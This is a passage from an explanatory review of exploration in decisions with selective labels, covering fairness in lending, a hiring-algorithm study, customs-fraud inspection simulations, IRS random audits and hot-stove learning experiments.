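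In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh, Kilbertus and colleagues (2026) favour some exploration in consequential decisions but also set out the case against it. The central objection is that two people with the same file can get different decisions. This could breach European non-discrimination law, depending on the legal criteria, but Lee and colleagues say the question needs more legal analysis.

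They add that a good average result for a group doesn't protect the decision-maker from liability for what it did to one person during the trial. Customers may also reject the procedure even if it is legal. Lee and colleagues cite research which found that whether people consider a random procedure fair depends partly on how familiar it is. People might therefore accept a lottery for school places but not a random number inside a credit model.

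Exploration can also take a long time to improve decisions. Lee and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, the exploring policies didn't overtake the deterministic one until about step 50. In the COMPAS experiment, that is roughly 200,000 simulated decisions. Many real decision-makers would never make that many, so exploration would have harmed people without producing a better policy.

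The main reply is that a strict rule also harms people. If the lender rejects band B, 800 of every 1,000 people it turns away would have repaid. Nobody knows which 800, so none of them can show that their own rejection was a mistake, and they are unlikely to complain or sue. The defaults that exploration produces are visible, so a comparison that counts only visible harm will favour the strict rule even when that rule does more damage.

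The objection about equal treatment is also weaker than it looks. The usual definition of individual fairness requires that similar people have similar *probabilities* of each outcome. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* counts a policy π as unfair to a pair of people if

π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α

where d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, and α is a small tolerance. A lender that gives everyone in band B a 5% chance treats them all alike by this standard. A lender with a hard cutoff at 650 does not treat a score of 649 like a score of 650, because one person is certain to be rejected and the other is certain to get the loan. A policy whose acceptance probability falls gradually with the score can satisfy the definition where the hard cutoff fails.

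Someone who loses the draw may not find an equal chance very comforting when their neighbour with the same file gets a loan and they don't. Whether an equal chance is enough is a moral question that the definition doesn't settle.

A lender that explores without randomness, for example by accepting every twentieth applicant, still treats identical people differently. An optimistic rule accepts everyone in a band until it has enough evidence to reject them all, so it treats people alike on any given day but not across months. To learn about a group it currently rejects, a lender has to accept some of its members, and unless it accepts all of them forever, others like them will be rejected.

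The remaining replies concern how to limit the harm. A lender can explore only near its cutoff or offer small trial loans. These methods work fairly well for lending but less well for bail, where the worst failures are much more serious than a default and there is often no equivalent of a small trial loan.

### Groups about which the lender knows less

Lee and colleagues argue that a minority applicant should not be disadvantaged by the model's uncertainty, especially if that uncertainty comes from a history of exclusion. One rule they propose accepts anyone whose upper confidence bound reaches the cutoff.

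Suppose a lender has seen 600 repayments in 1,000 loans to one group and 6 in 10 to another. Both estimates are 60%, but the upper ends of the 95% intervals are about 63% and 90%. If the lender accepts groups whose upper end is above two thirds, it rejects the first group and accepts the second. Lee and colleagues distinguish this rule from affirmative action because it depends on uncertainty and would favour any group with few records. A court might still look at the rule's effects, which differ by group.

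The rule also exposes the less-known group to more risk. If that group's true repayment rate is 60%, four in ten of the new borrowers will default. Members of the better-known group avoid these defaults because the lender already knows they are a bad risk and turns them away. The same policy can look like a fairer chance or a heavier burden of exploration, depending on whether the loans turn out well.

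Lee and colleagues tested several methods on simulated loan applications over ten quarters. Three explored among applicants in an uncertain range, and a fourth trained the model on an objective that included estimated gains and losses on rejected applicants. When the historical data was moderately biased, the fourth method reduced the gaps between groups at little or no cost in profit. The exploring methods performed much like a model that didn't explore.

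The simulation therefore gives little support for exploration. It isn't strong evidence against exploration either, because in the first quarter the lender saw the outcomes of all applicants and so never had the gap in its data that exploration is meant to fill.

The fourth method's success is also hard to interpret. For each rejected applicant, the printed objective adds the profit that the lender's own model predicts from a loan to that person. Training can therefore improve the score by raising the predictions for rejected applicants, whether or not they would repay. Higher predictions might counteract a bias against a group, but they don't provide information about the group's true repayment rate.

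### Proving that a policy is fair

Selective labels also make it difficult for a lender to measure how fairly it treats two groups. One measure in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* is equality of opportunity, which requires the lender to accept the same share of each group's good applicants. In the lender's own records, this share is always 100% for both groups, because the lender only learns whether an applicant was good after accepting them. The records therefore never show a gap. The paper proves that for its other measures too, a zero gap among accepted people doesn't guarantee a zero gap in the population.

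The lender can instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. If it does this to compare the shares of two groups that would repay, then

observed gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the model's average error on those people. Suppose 80% of each group would repay. The lender rejects 60% of group 0 and underestimates their repayment rate by 25 percentage points, but makes no average error on group 1. It will see a gap of 15 points that doesn't exist. With errors in the other direction, it could overlook a real gap of the same size.

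The true gap stays below a limit ω if the observed gap and the part due to prediction errors are each below ω/2. The lender can reduce the part due to prediction errors by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people from the group it predicts badly. But it can estimate its errors on rejected people only if everyone it might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy, so guaranteeing fairness by this method requires exploration.

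The paper turns these conditions into an algorithm, SELLF, which penalises policies that make accepted and rejected people too different. In a simulated lending market, scores rose by one point after a repayment and fell by one after a default, and the break-even rate was 0.8. Each lender started with 1,000 units.

| Lender | Gap in opportunity | Reward, including the initial 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
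| Maximises profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Existing fairness methods, using accepted people only | 0.30–0.41 | 1,627–1,630 |
| Fairness method that sees all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, rejecting anyone with an acceptance chance below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The existing methods barely reduced the gap, as one would expect if the gap they measured was always zero. SELLF nearly closed it but made about 60% less profit than the lender that ignored fairness, partly because it accepted riskier applicants, some of whom would have defaulted and ended up with lower scores. The version of SELLF that refused the least promising applicants outright kept more of the profit and was almost as fair, though it broke the condition that everyone should have a chance.

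Results were less clear in the other two simulations. In the one based on COMPAS records, the break-even rate was 0.9 and no method made a profit from releasing people. One method finished with exactly 1,000 units, the amount a court would have if it released nobody. SELLF finished with 991 and reduced the gap in accuracy between groups from 0.09 to 0.05. In a simulation of school admissions, SELLF reduced the gap in exam success from 0.15 to 0.12, but no method reached the target of 0.05.

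A plain-language summary on the conference's page for *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* says that the results "prove that it is possible to deploy fair AI in real-world scenarios". This overstates the results, since all three environments were simulations with simple assumptions about how people respond to decisions.

*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* instead relies on people to identify unfair treatment. In each round, several applicants arrive and a panel of auditors looks at their acceptance probabilities. The panel reports a pair of applicants if a large enough share of its members think the policy treats the two too differently. The auditors don't have to agree with one another or write down a formula for who counts as similar.

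The learner can't count its wrong rejections, but it can still compare policies. If accepting a good applicant scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting anyone scores 0, the policy with the highest score also makes the fewest mistakes.

The paper proves that a learner can reduce both its average number of extra mistakes and its average number of fairness violations towards zero, compared with the best policy that would have satisfied the auditors. The learner may need to randomise to achieve this, so in this setting randomness helps to treat similar people similarly. But the guarantee covers averages over many rounds, so people who apply early may still be treated unfairly while the learner finds out what the auditors object to.

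## Evidence from hiring, lending, inspections and laboratory experiments

Exploration is less expensive for an employer than for a lender, because an employer can try out an applicant with an interview, while a lender has to make a loan. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses one company's records to compare a greedy screening algorithm with one that explores.

### Choosing whom to interview

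The Fortune 500 company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their files, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues count an applicant as a success if an interview would lead to an accepted job offer, so they could see outcomes only for the 5% whom the recruiters interviewed.

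Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to the 39,947 applications that followed. The supervised model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model, a version of the upper confidence bound method, added a bonus for applicants whose features were rare in its training data. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers updated both models after every 100 applications.

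| Who picked the interviewees | Share Black or Hispanic | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10 |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32 (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27 (estimated) |

About 13% of the applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic. Both models also picked more women than the recruiters did.

The supervised model had the higher yield, so the improvement over the recruiters came from better prediction rather than exploration. Exploration seems to have reduced hires by about five per 100 interviews, but with it the company would have interviewed nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as under the supervised model.

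The company never used either model, and the estimated yields are probably higher than it would have achieved. At a 27% yield, its roughly 2,300 interviews would have produced over 600 hires, but it made a little over 200. If it had no vacancies beyond those it filled, some good candidates would have lost out to others, and the benefit would have been fewer interviews per hire.

The bonus may also be larger than Li and colleagues say. They describe the exploring model's score as the upper end of a 95% range, but the printed formula leaves out the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When one interview in ten leads to a hire, that standard deviation is 0.3, so the printed bonus is about three times the usual 95% margin. If the code follows the formula, the model explored much more than described, and a smaller bonus might have given a higher yield and a less diverse group.

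Part of the bonus went to applicants because their race or ethnicity was rare in the data. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. The yield also fell slightly.

They also tried a supervised model with a quota that required its picks to match the racial mix of the applicants. Its estimated yield was about 10%. This is weaker evidence against quotas than it seems, because the change in racial mix can't explain the whole drop. The quota moved only about 17% of the interviews from one group to another. Even if everyone who lost an interview would have become a hire, and none of their replacements would have, the yield would have fallen from 32% to no less than 15%. The remaining loss probably came from applying the quota to every batch of 100 applicants,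 which forced the model to pick people from each group even when the batch had no good candidates from that group.

### Estimating what the missing interviews would have shown

The recruiters had not interviewed many of the people the models picked, so Li and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes in three ways, each with different assumptions.

The simplest comparison used only people whom the recruiters had interviewed. Li and colleagues built a third model that imitated the recruiters' preferences, and had each model keep the top half of the interviewees. The company had hired 17% of the people whom only the supervised model kept, against 7% of those whom only the imitation model kept. The exploring model beat the imitation model by a similar margin. It also did slightly better than the supervised model: the company had hired 11% of the people whom only the exploring model kept,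 against 8% of those whom only the supervised model kept. This reverses their order in the table above, so it isn't clear that exploration lowered the yield.

This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected. The recruiters may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants even if they were bad at ranking the rest. For the estimates in the table, Li and colleagues therefore used inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to interviewees who resemble the people the recruiters usually rejected. This works if the recruiters had no useful information beyond what the models had. That is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters. They did, however, see some details missing from the data, such as university names.

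The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had useful private information, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees. They didn't, which supports the assumption behind the weighting.

Li and colleagues then used the same variation to study borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. The estimated hiring rate was 8.5% for those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% for those with low scores. For the supervised model, the rates were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are in the expected direction but are only weak evidence, because they are about as large as their standard errors. These results also can't confirm yields of 27% or 32%, which concern a different group of people.

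All three methods require that the recruiters interviewed some applicants like the ones the models picked. Li and colleagues checked this and found no picks whose estimated chance of an interview was close to zero. The recruiters were therefore not rejecting everyone of some kind, which is the trap Kilbertus and colleagues describe. If they had been, there would have been no outcomes to reweight for those applicants, and the study could not have measured what the company was missing.

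### Whether the hiring models learned anything

The supervised model was greedy, but it received new data, as the exploring model did. Li and colleagues could add an applicant's outcome to a model's data only if the model had picked the applicant and the company had also interviewed them. In their example, the exploring model picks 50 theatre graduates, of whom the recruiters interviewed five. The researchers could therefore add only five outcomes, whereas a company using the model would get all 50. With fewer outcomes, the model would remain uncertain about theatre graduates for longer and keep giving them a bonus.

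Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the sixteen months. The supervised model's estimated yield seemed to decline towards that of the exploring model, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference. The real records therefore show what happens when a model gives unusual applicants a bonus, but not the main benefit expected in theory, which is better decisions later on.

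To look for this benefit, Li and colleagues changed the data so that Black applicants' chances of being hired if interviewed rose steadily during 2018 until they reached 100%, while other applicants' chances stayed the same. The exploring model found the change quickly and came to pick almost only Black applicants. The supervised model took much longer, and presumably found the change at all because it had never stopped picking Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group's chances fell instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it picked from that group, which a fixed quota would not have done.

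### Customs inspections with known outcomes

Customs offices have the same problem as insurers, since they learn whether a shipment is fraudulent by inspecting it. Most inspect only a small share of imports. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, obtained records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all imports. They could therefore simulate a programme with fewer inspections by hiding the outcomes and revealing only those the programme would have found. Unlike the hiring study, this simulation requires no assumptions about missing outcomes.

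The simulated programme started with a month of complete data, then reduced its inspections from 100% of imports to 10% over several weeks. It retrained its model every week for the rest of the period, which lasted four or five years. One version always inspected the most suspicious shipments, while the other chose a tenth of its inspections at random. The table shows the extra tax each version raised, as a percentage of what a perfect choice of shipments would have raised.

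| Country | Most suspicious only | 90% most suspicious, 10% random | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 7.9% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 11.1% |

The last column shows the drawback of exploring all the time. Revelas and colleagues make the same point about insurance, where random investigations find little fraud because it is rare.

In countries M and N, random inspections made almost no difference. In country T, the programme that never explored raised little more revenue than one that picked shipments at random. It inspected 410,949 shipments, but these came from only 1,392 importers. The mixed programme inspected the same number, and the shipments it picked as suspicious alone came from 7,944 importers.

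Kim and colleagues also compared the two programmes shipment by shipment. About 62% of the greedy programme's inspections were of shipments that the mixed programme did not select, and only 5.9% of these were fraudulent. The average for all of country T's imports was 8.2%, so random selection would have found fraud at a higher rate than these inspections did. Of the suspicious shipments that only the mixed programme selected, 36.4% were fraudulent.

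One importer shows how a random inspection can have this effect. Between January 2015 and August 2017, it brought in 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated programme inspected none. A random inspection then found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. After retraining on this result, the mixed programme's model identified two more frauds by the same importer, worth $774 and $2,387. The greedy programme never found any of these frauds. Kim and colleagues found that the mixed programme inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, while the greedy programme inspected only 74 of them.

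The customs case is the clearest example of the trap in real records. It differs from the lending case because a lender can stop making loans to a band of applicants, while a customs office with a fixed number of inspections has to keep inspecting someone. In country T, the greedy programme kept selecting importers that had already been inspected, even though there was little reason to inspect most of them again.

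The method of exploring mattered much less than exploring at all. Kim and colleagues tried several methods that selected uncertain and varied shipments instead of random ones. In country T, the best of these raised the result from 56.7% to 57.7%.

### How much customs offices should explore

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a different prediction model, a fourth country and exploration rates from 0 to 100%. Concept drift means the relationship the model learned changes over time, for example because goods start coming from new countries.

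The greedy programme failed again in country T. In the last six months, it found 9.6% of the frauds that a perfect choice of inspections would have found, while purely random inspection found 10.0%. A programme with 10% random inspections found 44.7%. Since the failure occurred with two quite different models, it probably wasn't due to a quirk of either one.

In country C, exploration found less fraud at first and more later. Over the whole period, the greedy programme found 27.8% of the attainable frauds, slightly more than the 26.6% found by a programme with 20% random inspections. In the last six months, the exploring programme found 29.9% and the greedy one 26.4%. Mai and colleagues chose the 20% rate because it did best in those six months, so some of this difference may be due to luck. The same caveat applies to country T, but the difference there is far too large to be explained by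 luck.

The greedy programme did best in countries M and N, but Kim and colleagues had found a very small advantage for exploring in both. The safest conclusion is that exploring makes little difference there, and that whether it helps or hurts depends on the model and the number of inspections.

A customs office can't know in advance which kind of country it is in. Mai and colleagues therefore designed ADAPT, which adjusts the exploration rate using the programme's recent results and a measure of how much new imports differ from those of the last four weeks. The table shows the percentage of attainable frauds found over the whole period.

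| Country | Greedy | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| C | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| T | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| M | 65.5% | 58.7% |
| N | 79.5% | 76.6% |

ADAPT prevented the collapse in country T, but it did somewhat worse than the greedy programme in countries M and N, where there was no such risk. The benefit was greatest for new importers. In country T, ADAPT raised 13.2% of the attainable revenue from them, while the greedy programme raised 1.1%.

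Mai and colleagues attribute the greedy programme's failures to drift. In countries T and C, its revenue was lower in weeks when imports had changed more, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.23. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because countries C and N ended up with similar drift scores of around 0.2 and exploration helped only in C. A change in imports does harm only if it changes which shipments are fraudulent and the programme isn't already inspecting the new kind of fraudulent shipment.

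These simulations assume that importers would have committed the same frauds if officers had inspected only 10% of shipments as they did when officers inspected nearly all of them. Some would probably have cheated more, or learned which shipments the model did not select. Random inspections would then have an additional advantage, because importers cannot predict them.

### Random tax audits and random loans

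The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deliberately explores by auditing some tax returns at random, separately from its targeted audits of returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year, at different rates for different types of taxpayer. The IRS trains one of its main models for finding suspicious returns only on these random audits, so mistakes in the targeted audits can't distort the model's data.

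Random audits avoid the trap, but they check a return almost line by line and burden many people who have paid what they owe. The IRS also gives up whatever it could have learned from the targeted audits. Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single programme could do the work of both the random and the targeted audits. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they covered the whole population of taxpayers, and used several algorithms to choose which returns to audit each year, based on 500 pieces of information per return.

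Greedy selection did well at raising revenue, but it produced a large bias in estimates of the total tax people underreport, which the IRS also needs. A small amount of random selection greatly reduced this bias.

An algorithm can make good decisions from inaccurate estimates. Suppose the lender with three equal bands believes that band C would repay 30% of its loans, when the true rate is 50%. Rejecting the band is right at either rate, so the error costs the lender nothing. But its estimate of the repayment rate among all applicants is almost seven percentage points too low. Exploration can therefore be necessary for accurate estimates of the population even when it adds nothing to profit.

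Henderson and colleagues' method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first selects some of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It then groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws the remaining audits at random, with higher chances for the riskier groups. Because every return has a known chance of selection, inverse propensity weighting gives an unbiased estimate of total underreporting. Its revenue was comparable to that of the other methods, but its estimate varied more from one draw to the next.

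An optimistic method, which adds a bonus for uncertain predictions, audited more people with high incomes without raising more money. Predictions for high earners had larger errors, so the method gave those cases larger bonuses. Such bonuses are meant to direct exploration to cases the learner knows little about, but they may direct it to cases that are inherently hard to predict.

The audit study is better evidence about the value of random data for measurement than about how a bad decision rule can persist. Its algorithms started with a random sample of taxpayers, which is much better initial data than most lenders have, and the greedy algorithm did not keep repeating a bad rule.

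A lender can get similar data by approving some applicants at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used loans from a randomised trial to test methods for training and evaluating credit-scoring models. They found that reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, improved the models only modestly. Correcting how the models were evaluated was more useful, and they estimated that using the corrected evaluation to choose the acceptance rate could raise profit by about 8%. The random loans let them check these methods against the population that applies for credit. The study didn't compare lenders over time, so it doesn't show whether a lender that keeps making such loans for years earns more than one that doesn't.

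### Experiments on people

Human decision-makers can fall into the same trap as algorithms. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action policies can lead to lasting gains in minority representation, and a 1990 study by Whatley, which found something similar about the racial integration of firms after the First World War. We would expect this if employers had been too pessimistic and corrected their beliefs once they had to hire people they would otherwise have rejected. But the gains may have lasted for other reasons. For example, the new employees may have recommended their friends, or the employer may have already paid the costs of changing how it recruits.

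Laboratory experiments can rule out such explanations, because the experimenter decides who sees which outcomes. Psychologists and organisation theorists call the basic pattern the "hot stove effect", a name Jerker Denrell and James March introduced in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

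Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with a computer game about beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Good beans gave the player energy and bad ones took it away, but players found out which kind a bean was only if they chose to eat it. They learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones. Eating a bad bean they thought was good corrected the mistake, but they went on avoiding many good beans they thought were bad.

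When the game showed the value of every bean, whether or not the player ate it, this difference disappeared. People could therefore learn which beans were good, but had failed to do so because they did not see the value of the beans they avoided. The comparison is a direct test of the trap, since the two versions of the game differed in the feedback that players received.

The trap can also arise without an unlucky start. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, studied cases where people pay attention to too few features. Suppose applicants default only if they have both a low income and a short credit history. A loan officer who notices only that low-income borrowers default more often may start rejecting all of them. The officer then never sees that low-income applicants with a long credit history repay. The simpler rule works well for everyone the officer still accepts,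 so nothing in the new records contradicts it. Participants in the experiments often fell into this kind of trap, even when the researchers introduced changes that should have helped them avoid it.

These experiments are strong evidence that missing feedback can cause false beliefs to persist, but they don't show how many trial loans a lender should make. The players risked only points in a game and had to rely on memory, whereas a lender has records and can calculate how uncertain its estimates are. One version of the game also revealed every outcome, but a lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.
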